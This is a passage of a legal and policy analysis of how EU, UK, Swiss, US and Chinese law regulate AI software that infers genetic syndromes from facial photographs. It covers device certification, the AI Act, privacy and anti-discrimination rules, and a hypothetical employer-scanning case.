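Makers of devices in every class must keep technical documentation, evaluate the clinical evidence and monitor the product after sale. G_NIUS's *CE marking*, a French government guide, explains that checks become stricter as the class rises, but makers must prove the performance they claim whatever the class. In class IIa, the maker must also update its safety report at least every two years.

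FDNA's product file mentions no CE mark or European class for Face2Gene, although doctors in Germany and the Netherlands have used the app. Face2Gene may still have a CE mark, because a maker can put it in the app itself. A transition period also lets software that was in class I under earlier European rules stay on the market until the end of 2028 without a new certificate, if its maker applied for one in time and hasn't significantly changed the product.

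### GestaltMatcher and software made by hospitals

GestaltMatcher Database's *What is GestaltMatcher AI?* calls the program a "diagnostic support tool" and says it is used in clinical settings as well as research. On that description, GestaltMatcher is a device in at least class IIa. Neither this page nor GestaltMatcher's home page mentions a CE mark or a device class. GestaltMatcher is free, open-source and run by a non-profit association, but it could still fall under the MDR, which also covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. It is less clear whether a non-profit's web service is a commercial activity.

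Hospitals have another option. Under Article 5(5) of the MDR, a hospital can make a device for its own patients without a notified body or a CE mark. It still has to meet the general safety and performance requirements, and it must:

- make the device on a non-industrial scale and not transfer it to another legal entity
- run a quality management system and document how it makes the device
- justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs as well
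- publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its use

Genetics departments already use the matching rule for laboratory tests. In its *Declaration under Art. 5 (5)* (2025), the institute of human genetics at Universitätsklinikum Essen states that it made a test on its own premises and uses it only there.

University Hospital Bonn could plausibly use GestaltMatcher for its own patients in this way, and could justify the choice by pointing to ultra-rare disorders that a commercial product doesn't cover. The exemption fits the public service badly, because an association runs that service for doctors at many hospitals. GestaltMatcher also offers clinics help with installing the software locally, which keeps photographs inside the clinic, but it isn't clear that a hospital has made a program if it only installs somebody else's finished version. A hospital that built its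 own version from the open-source code would have a better claim, but it would have to test and document that version, and other hospitals doing the same would repeat much of the work.

### When the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a medical device that is an AI system, or contains one as a safety component, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Software for diagnosing syndromes therefore qualifies if it is in class IIa or above, but class I software may not. Software that a hospital makes for its own use probably doesn't qualify either, because no notified body assesses it. The Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover high-risk systems.

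Article 10 of the Act requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used, and suited to the geographical setting. Developers must look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. A training set that is two thirds European might be acceptable on average for a program sold across Europe, but the program could still work poorly for Congolese patients at a hospital in Brussels.

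To look for such gaps, developers need to know patients' ancestry, which European privacy law treats as sensitive. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, lets them use this information when strictly necessary to find or correct bias. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. They must not share the sensitive data with anyone else, and must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. These conditions suit a company checking its own product, but would not cover GMDB's practice of sharing ancestry records with outside researchers, which needs another legal basis, such as the patients' consent.

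The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by safety laws such as the MDR. The later date applies to syndrome software.

A product lawfully on the market by then is exempt from the new duties until its maker significantly changes the design. This could discourage improvement, because a company that retrained its network on more African patients might lose its exemption, while a competitor that left an old network unchanged would keep it. It is uncertain whether adding patients to a gallery would count as a change in design.

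### An unsettled link between the two laws

Device makers wanted the MDR alone to govern AI in their products. During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties would not apply to them directly. The final law moved only machinery. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, regretted that medical devices were not moved.

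The Omnibus loosened the link. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited because device law already gives equal or better protection. The duties it may consider include the rules on data and documentation. The MDR has no detailed equivalent of the rule on representative data, so the Commission would struggle to justify dropping that rule.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a second reform, which could go further by changing the MDR to put device law first. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a testing company, told the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) that the proposal would in effect move the AI requirements into the device regulations. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará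 en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. Nothing changes until Parliament and the national governments agree on a text, so medical devices are still subject to both laws.

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that a separate AI assessment would repeat the device assessment "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". The Omnibus already addresses part of this complaint by making the AI requirements part of the device assessment, so one notified body can check both. But the data rules do add a meaningful check, because without them a maker could show that its program works well on average and never look for a gap like the one between Congolese and Flemish children.

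Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to the earlier proposal because devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, gave a similar warning about the MDR reform in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Its members earn money from assessments and MedTech Europe's members pay for them, so both groups have a financial interest. For patients, it matters less which law contains the data rules than whether those rules remain as strong after the move.

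### Britain and Switzerland

The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, where device law still derives from the older European directives. Those rules let makers place much diagnostic software in class I and certify it themselves, although the government has long planned to tighten them. A foreign maker also needs a representative in the country. For example, the label of FotoFinder, a German skin-imaging system, declares compliance with the MDR, carries a separate British conformity mark and lists one representative in Britain and another in Switzerland. These extra requirements can matter as much as the main certificate to a small developer with few customers in each country.

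Swiss device law closely follows the MDR, including its rules for devices that hospitals make and use themselves. The *Déclaration publique* (2025) from Lausanne's university hospital, CHUV, lists the genetic tests and other devices of this kind in its genetics service. For each one, it gives the risk class, the intended use and whether the device meets all the safety requirements. A similar public list for facial analysis software would let patients' families see which hospitals use it and under what rules.

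### Whether developers must report accuracy by ancestry

None of these regimes explicitly requires the maker of a syndrome program to publish its accuracy for each ancestry group.

The AI Act comes closest. From August 2028, the technical documentation of a high-risk system must include its accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom it is meant to be used. The instructions for users must include performance for such groups "when appropriate". The Act doesn't name ancestry or define the groups, so a maker might report results only by age and sex. Notified bodies and authorities see the technical documentation, but doctors and families generally don't. Small companies will be able to use a simplified form for this documentation, and how much detail they give could depend on how the Commission designs it.

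The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires clinical evidence that suits the intended patients, but it doesn't require separate results for each patient group. In Britain, an independent review for the government recommended in 2024 that developers be open about the diversity of their data, but the recommendation isn't binding.

The FDA mentions ethnicity in its guidance on decision support. It recommends telling doctors whether the data represent their patients, and identifying groups for whom the program is untested or its performance varies widely. But this advice is for software that seeks the exemption, which facial analysis software can't get. Separate FDA guidance from 2017 recommends that makers analyse and report clinical studies of devices by age, race and ethnicity, but it is also not binding, and the maker of a product that never goes through FDA review has little reason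 to follow it.

A rule could not realistically require separate results for every combination of disorder and ancestry. Testing 30 patients from each of four ancestry groups for each of GMDB's 710 disorders would take 85,200 people, more than seven times as many as the database holds. A rule could more realistically require accuracy for each ancestry group, pooled over the disorders that the groups share, since about 440 photographs divided equally among four groups would probably reveal a gap of 17 percentage points. Makers could report these results with margins of error and state which groups are too small to judge. They should also report false alarms among healthy people.

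### Whether strict rules keep tools from patients

The European Commission (2025) itself accepts that weaknesses in the current device rules reduce the supply of devices and hinder innovation, which harms patients. Small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of Europe's device industry, according to the Commission's proposal, as published by the Council of the European Union. TMF, a German network for medical research, complains in its *Stellungnahme Kommentierung zur Revision von MDR und IVDR 2025* (2025) that the paperwork is out of proportion to the risk and that the rules fit software and AI badly. It considers the burden especially heavy for university medicine, where GestaltMatcher comes from.

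This argument is stronger for rare diseases. A company that sells software for a common cancer can spread the cost of certification over millions of patients. The developers of a free syndrome program have no sales to pay for it, and the disorders where families most need help have too few patients for a conventional clinical study. If Bonn withdrew GestaltMatcher because it couldn't afford a notified body's assessment, a child with an ultra-rare disorder might lose the only program with a matching patient in its gallery, and nobody would record that harm as a result of regulation.

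Certification is nevertheless possible in this field. In March 2026, enGenome (2026) announced a European class C certificate for eVai, its AI software for interpreting genetic variants. Class C is the second-highest class for laboratory diagnostics. eVai is a commercial product, so its certificate shows that a company can meet the rules but leaves open whether a university group or a charity could.

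Some regulatory duties are also more burdensome than others. Audits, repeated certificates and separate representatives for each country cost money whether or not they reveal a fault, and there is a good case for reducing them for non-profit tools whose suggestions will be checked by a genetic test. Reporting accuracy by ancestry group costs much less once a developer has a test set with recorded ancestry, and the Bonn group published such results in 2024 although no law required it. An exemption for rare-disease software could remove much of the audit, certificate and representative requirements but keep accuracy reporting. It could be stricter for programs that screen healthy children, because most of their alarms are false and parents have no geneticist advising them.

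## How privacy and discrimination law treats faces and what is inferred from them

When an employer scans an applicant's photograph for a genetic syndrome, privacy laws mainly control who may collect and process the image, while discrimination laws control how the employer may use the resulting conclusion about the applicant's health. European privacy law also covers the conclusion, because it treats an inferred illness as sensitive data. American law depends much more on who holds the information and how they got it, so it does not cover every use of software that infers a condition from a photograph.

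### Photographs and diagnoses under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers almost any photograph of an identifiable living person. Article 9 gives stronger protection to certain kinds of data, including health data, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely.

A photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when software processes it into a form that allows or confirms a person's identification. GestaltMatcher's embeddings probably qualify, since someone with the right neural network could use them to identify a patient. But Article 9 of the GDPR protects biometric data only if the purpose is to identify a person, and a geneticist who uploads a photograph already knows who the patient is.

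A photograph labelled "Kabuki syndrome" is health data, and a syndrome that software infers from an unlabelled photograph very probably is too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites a 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court, in a case about Meta, that processing which reveals sensitive information counts as processing sensitive data. The court added that it doesn't matter whether the information is correct, so a healthy man whom a program wrongly labels with Noonan syndrome has the same protection as a man who has it. In 2024 the court also treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data, although customers might have been buying for someone else. A ranked list of likely syndromes should count as health data by the same reasoning, but the court has not ruled on one.

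An inferred syndrome may also be genetic data. The GDPR defines genetic data as data about genetic characteristics that result "in particular" from a biological sample, which allows for other sources. The classification makes little difference under Article 9, which gives health data the same protection. It could matter in countries that have set stricter conditions for genetic data, as the GDPR allows.

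The GDPR doesn't protect people who have died. GMDB draws on decades of case reports, so the regulation probably doesn't cover some of its photographs, even though the diagnoses attached to them may reveal something about living relatives.

### Exceptions for care, consent and research

Article 9 prohibits processing sensitive data unless an exception applies. Hospitals can rely on the exception for diagnosis and care by staff bound by professional secrecy. Other users usually need the person's explicit consent.

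Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public". An insurer might try to rely on it to analyse profile pictures, but a woman who posts her portrait has published her face, not the syndrome that software infers from it. The GDPR does not apply to people who use data for purely personal or household purposes. Someone who checks a date's photograph at home might be exempt, but the website that analyses the picture would not be.

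The GDPR treats reusing data for research as compatible with its original purpose, and Article 9 allows research on sensitive data if EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards, so the rules differ between countries. German federal law, for example, allows such research without consent if the researchers' interest considerably outweighs the patient's.

The usual safeguard is pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. A code doesn't hide a face, so protecting photographs has to depend mainly on controlled access and specific consent.

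The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR in a separate law from the Digital Omnibus on AI. A leaked draft would have limited much of the protection for sensitive data to information that directly reveals a trait, which could have excluded a syndrome inferred from a face. Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the Commission dropped the change, which relieved the chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

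The remaining proposal would make research easier. Researchers might no longer have to assess whether a new use of data fits the purpose it was collected for, as long as they apply safeguards such as pseudonymisation, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal also widens the definition of scientific research. A wide definition could help a hospital that wants to train software on old patient photographs, but also a company that describes product development as research.

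EDRi also opposes a new exception that would let sensitive data remain in an AI system if removing them took disproportionate effort. This could affect patients who withdraw from a training set, because removing a photograph's influence from a network can require retraining it. However, the exception seems to be meant for sensitive data that developers collect by accident, so it may not cover GMDB, which collects diagnoses deliberately.

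None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, and must still negotiate with the European Parliament.

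### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act bans biometric categorisation systems that infer a person's race, sexual orientation or sex life, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, or membership of a trade union. Health and genetic conditions are not on the list, so a company would break this rule by selling software for finding gay men in dating pictures, but not by selling software for finding people with Williams syndrome.

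The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended Article 5 to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It did not add health or genetic conditions to the traits that software is barred from inferring.

Article 5 separately bans the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases. A developer who scraped patients' pictures from support groups' pages could argue that the ban does not apply because the pictures were for recognising syndromes, not people. The GDPR would still apply to them.

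The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list ethnic origin among the traits that make a system high-risk, while inferring race is banned. A version of FaceKit that estimated a patient's ancestry to choose a reference population could be high-risk or banned, depending on whether the estimate counts as ethnic origin or race. Developers face less legal risk when they label a lawfully acquired dataset to check whether it represents different groups, because the ban doesn't cover that kind of labelling.

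### Health inference as a high-risk use

Systems that infer health or genetic conditions from a face fall into the AI Act's high-risk category for biometric categorisation. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a system is in this category if it takes biometric data as input and infers a trait that Article 9 of the GDPR protects. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it doesn't require that the data can identify anyone.

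One of the guidelines' examples is software that analyses how patients walk and sorts them by stage of disease. Software that sorts patients by syndrome from their faces is similar. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the biometric category extends far into the life sciences. A syndrome program that a hospital builds for its own patients may avoid high-risk status under the medical device route, which depends on an outside assessment, but it could still be high-risk under the biometric category. The duties for that category start in December 2027, eight months before those for medical devices.

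A provider can sometimes avoid the Act's high-risk classification by showing that its system poses little risk. This exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which would include a program that evaluates individuals' health. The high-risk list also covers AI used to select job applicants and AI used to assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance.

Some uses may still fall outside the rules. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists age-estimation software that keeps children off betting sites as an example outside the category, since age isn't a protected trait. If an insurer bought a program like FAHR-FaceAge to find customers who look old for their age, the insurer would arguably be inferring health, but the vendor could say it sold only an age estimate. A program that reported "eyes unusually far apart" without naming a syndrome would raise the same problem.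 The Future of Privacy Forum sees a similar weakness in the Article 5 ban, because developers might avoid explicitly inferring a sensitive trait but still make much the same outcome possible.

A system classed as high-risk under the AI Act can still be unlawful under other EU or national law, according to the Commission's guidelines. For an employer or insurer, the GDPR is therefore the more important obstacle. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it.

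### HIPAA and American health records

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), allows two ways of de-identifying patient data. One is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including full-face photographs. The other is to have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small, which would be difficult for a recognisable face. A hospital that wants to give photographs of patients' faces to outside researchers therefore normally needs each patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

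HIPAA binds healthcare providers, health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and companies that handle patient data for them. If a doctor uploads a photograph to Face2Gene, HIPAA binds the doctor and may also bind FDNA. If a mother uploads the same photograph to an app she found on her own, HIPAA probably doesn't apply. It also doesn't stop a life insurer or an employer from analysing a picture found online.

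### Why a face scan is not a genetic test

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) forbids employers to use genetic information in decisions such as hiring and firing, and forbids health insurers to use it for eligibility or premiums, according to the American Medical Association's *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*.

GINA defines a genetic test as an analysis of human DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites that detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes. A laboratory that finds the chromosome 7 deletion behind Williams syndrome in a blood sample performs a genetic test, but a program that correctly infers the same deletion from a photograph of a face doesn't, because a photograph contains none of these materials.

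Genetic information also includes family members' test results and diseases that have appeared in the family, according to *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*, a fact sheet from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). GINA probably doesn't apply if an employer scans an applicant's face and infers a syndrome. But if the employer infers the same syndrome from a picture of the applicant's daughter, it has arguably obtained information about a disease in the family, which GINA protects.

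A court might stretch the definition of a genetic test, but under another part of the law, GINA's restrictions on employers do not cover medical information about a disease that an employee already has, even one with a genetic cause. Most recognisable syndromes fit that description, because a specialist could diagnose them from signs already present.

Many Americans share the stronger concern about DNA. In the survey by Katsanis and colleagues, most people trusted employers to use facial images responsibly but did not trust them with DNA. They may have been thinking of uses such as entry badges, although about half considered facial recognition technology at least somewhat effective at diagnosing medical conditions.

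### How far disability law fills the gap

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers much of what GINA misses in employment. It protects people with an impairment that substantially limits them and people whom an employer regards as having an impairment, even if the employer is wrong. An applicant rejected because software wrongly suggested Noonan syndrome can therefore bring a claim. This matters because most people flagged in a general population would be healthy.

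The ADA also forbids medical examinations before a job offer. The federal agency that enforces the law defines these as procedures that seek information about a person's impairments or health. A syndrome scan fits this definition well, even though nobody touches the applicant, but courts have not settled the question. After making an offer, an employer may require a medical examination if everyone starting the same kind of job has one. If the examination reveals a disability, the employer needs a job-related reason to withdraw the offer because of it.

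The law has a more serious gap in how it treats predictions of future illness. In 2019, two federal appeals courts held that the ADA doesn't protect people whom an employer turns away because it fears they will become impaired later. GINA would help if that fear came from a DNA test, but an applicant who was still healthy might have no federal protection if it came from a program that estimated biological age or survival from a photograph.

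GINA and the employment part of the ADA exempt employers with fewer than 15 employees. GINA also does not cover life, disability or long-term-care insurers, as The Jackson Laboratory, a genetics research institute, points out. The ADA lets insurers classify risks in ways that state law permits.

### State laws on biometrics and health data

Illinois has the best-known biometric law in the United States, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects a scan of face geometry, it must explain the purpose in writing and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

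The Act exempts information captured from a patient in a health care setting, as well as images of the body used to diagnose an illness. These exemptions protect a genetics clinic that uses Face2Gene but should not protect an employer, since a job applicant is not a patient.

Photographs are also exempt, but courts have allowed claims over face measurements extracted from them. In 2020 a federal court let Illinois residents pursue a case against IBM, which had built a research dataset of facial measurements from public pictures. FaceKit's measurements are similar. However, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that numbers derived from a face fall outside the Act if they can't identify anyone. A company that deleted its embeddings and kept only syndrome scores would try to argue that this ruling covers it.

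Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, addresses inference more directly. It protects data about a person's past, present or future health, including information that an algorithm derives from non-health data. This clearly covers a syndrome inferred from a holiday photo. Companies need consent to collect such data unless they need it to provide a service the person has asked for, and people can sue companies that break the law. Nevada has a similar law but does not give people the right to sue.

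These laws don't fully cover employers and insurers, who are among those with the strongest motives for misuse. Washington's law doesn't protect people acting in an employment context, which probably excludes job applicants. Illinois exempts financial institutions covered by federal financial privacy law, which generally include life insurers. Washington exempts data governed by that federal law.

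Colorado has narrowed the employment gap. Since July 2025, employers there can make consent to biometric collection a condition of employment only for a few purposes, which include building access, timekeeping and safety but not screening for genetic conditions.

### China's 2025 rules

Su and colleagues observed in a 2022 article, quoted by Machado and colleagues, that China had no facial recognition law. Rules specific to facial recognition took effect there in June 2025. Organisations must have a specific purpose and a real need, assess the risks beforehand and, where they rely on consent, ensure that it is voluntary and explicit. They need a parent's consent for children under 14.

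China's rules on facial recognition define it as a way of identifying individuals, so they probably don't cover software that only names a syndrome. They also exempt research and algorithm training. A 2023 draft would have set limits on using facial recognition to analyse a person's ethnicity, religion or health, but the final version omitted them. China's general privacy law still treats biometric and medical data as sensitive and usually requires separate consent.

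### An employer scans job applicants

Suppose a company with 200 employees runs applicants' photographs through a model that predicts genetic syndromes before interviewing anyone. It rejects Anna, who has Noonan syndrome, and Ben, whom the model wrongly identifies as having it.

If the company is in Lyon, it is allowed to look at the photographs that Anna and Ben sent with their applications. Running the photographs through the model creates health data about both applicants, so the company needs an exception under Article 9. Consent is unlikely to qualify, because applicants who need a job are rarely free to refuse. No employment law requires the scan, and neither applicant has published a diagnosis. The scan is therefore almost certainly unlawful, even if the company rejects neither of them.

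The AI Act doesn't ban the model, but the company has to tell applicants about it. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, they will cover the model both as biometric categorisation and as a recruitment tool.

Separately, the rejections may break discrimination law. EU law forbids employers to discriminate over disability, which protects Anna if her condition limits her working life over the long term. It less clearly protects Ben, who has no disability. French law may help him, because it also forbids discrimination over physical appearance and genetic characteristics.

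If the company is in Chicago, HIPAA doesn't bind it as an employer and GINA probably doesn't cover the scan. The ADA probably does, since the model is used to obtain medical information before a job offer. Anna and Ben can also argue that the company regarded them as impaired. Illinois's biometric law gives them a further claim if the company extracted their face geometry without a written release. If the company bought the scores from a vendor, federal law on background reports may require it to get their permission and show them the report before rejecting them.

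With only ten employees, the Chicago company would be outside both GINA and the ADA. Illinois's discrimination law would still apply, because it covers even employers with one employee. In a state with a higher threshold, Anna might have no discrimination claim.

Under the law as written, the company would probably lose in both cities. The European case is simpler because the scan is unlawful, whereas the American case depends on whether a court considers the scan a medical examination. But Anna and Ben would receive an ordinary rejection and might never suspect a scan. In Lyon they could demand a copy of the data the company holds about them, though a dishonest employer could delete the scores. Most American applicants lack this right.

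### Hospitals, researchers and life insurers

| User | Processing a face in the EU | Acting on an inferred syndrome in the EU | Processing a face in the US | Acting on an inferred syndrome in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Lawful for care under professional secrecy | Lawful for diagnosis, but the software may be high-risk | Lawful for treatment under HIPAA; exempt from Illinois's biometric law | Lawful for diagnosis and care |
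| Researcher | Needs consent or a national research law, with safeguards | AI Act exempts systems built only for research; GDPR limits other uses of the results | Hospital pictures need authorisation or a waiver; public pictures often need no ethics review | Few federal limits on the inference itself |
| Life insurer | Usually needs explicit consent | High-risk use; national insurance law decides whether the insurer may refuse cover | Outside HIPAA and largely exempt in Illinois and Washington | Outside GINA; state insurance law decides |

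The hospital has the most freedom under both systems, as it should. The systems differ most in how they treat the life insurer. In the United States, an insurer can already ask applicants for their medical records, so a face scan adds little information about someone with a known diagnosis. A scan matters more for people who have never been diagnosed and for policies sold without a medical examination.

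State law can limit this. Florida forbids life insurers to use genetic information unless the applicant has a related diagnosis, but it defines that information as the result of genetic testing, so it has the same gap as GINA. Colorado forbids insurers to use outside data or algorithms in ways that discriminate unfairly based on disability, among other traits. This rule suits photographs better because it doesn't depend on what the insurer analysed.

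### Proposals to close the gaps

The EU could add health and genetic conditions to the traits that Article 5 forbids software to infer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Europe's data protection authorities asked in 2021 for a broader ban on any use of AI to recognise human features in publicly accessible spaces. That ban would stop cameras from scanning passers-by but would not cover an employer who analysed photos from application forms.

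Simply adding health to the list would also ban Face2Gene and GestaltMatcher. The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools avoids this problem by making an exception for medical and safety reasons. A ban on inferring health from faces could likewise be limited to employment, education and insurance, although lawmakers would have to prevent employers from calling every scan a matter of occupational health. The GDPR already makes most of these scans unlawful, but it applies to those who process personal data. An Article 5 ban would also cover vendors that sell the software but may never process such data themselves.

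The US Congress could define genetic information by what someone learns instead of by the material a laboratory analyses, using Washington State's wording on inferred health data as a model. If the definition were too broad, an interviewer who recognised Down syndrome by sight would have acquired genetic information. Limiting the rule to deliberate analysis by software would avoid this. A smaller reform would amend the ADA to state that facial analysis for health conditions is a medical examination and to protect people whom employers reject over a predicted illness. This would close most of the employment gap without changing GINA.

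Better definitions won't help people who never learn that they were scanned. One article in the review by Machado and colleagues calls for oversight by an independent body. An agency with the power to inspect hiring software could find scans that no applicant would discover, but inspections cost money and would miss a manager who uses a free program on a laptop.

Life insurers have a serious objection to stricter rules. If applicants know they are likely to die early and the insurer doesn't, they have a reason to buy more cover, which raises premiums for everyone else. This justifies asking applicants about diagnoses they know of, but it is a poor reason to scan their faces, since people who don't know they have a syndrome can't have bought extra cover because of it.
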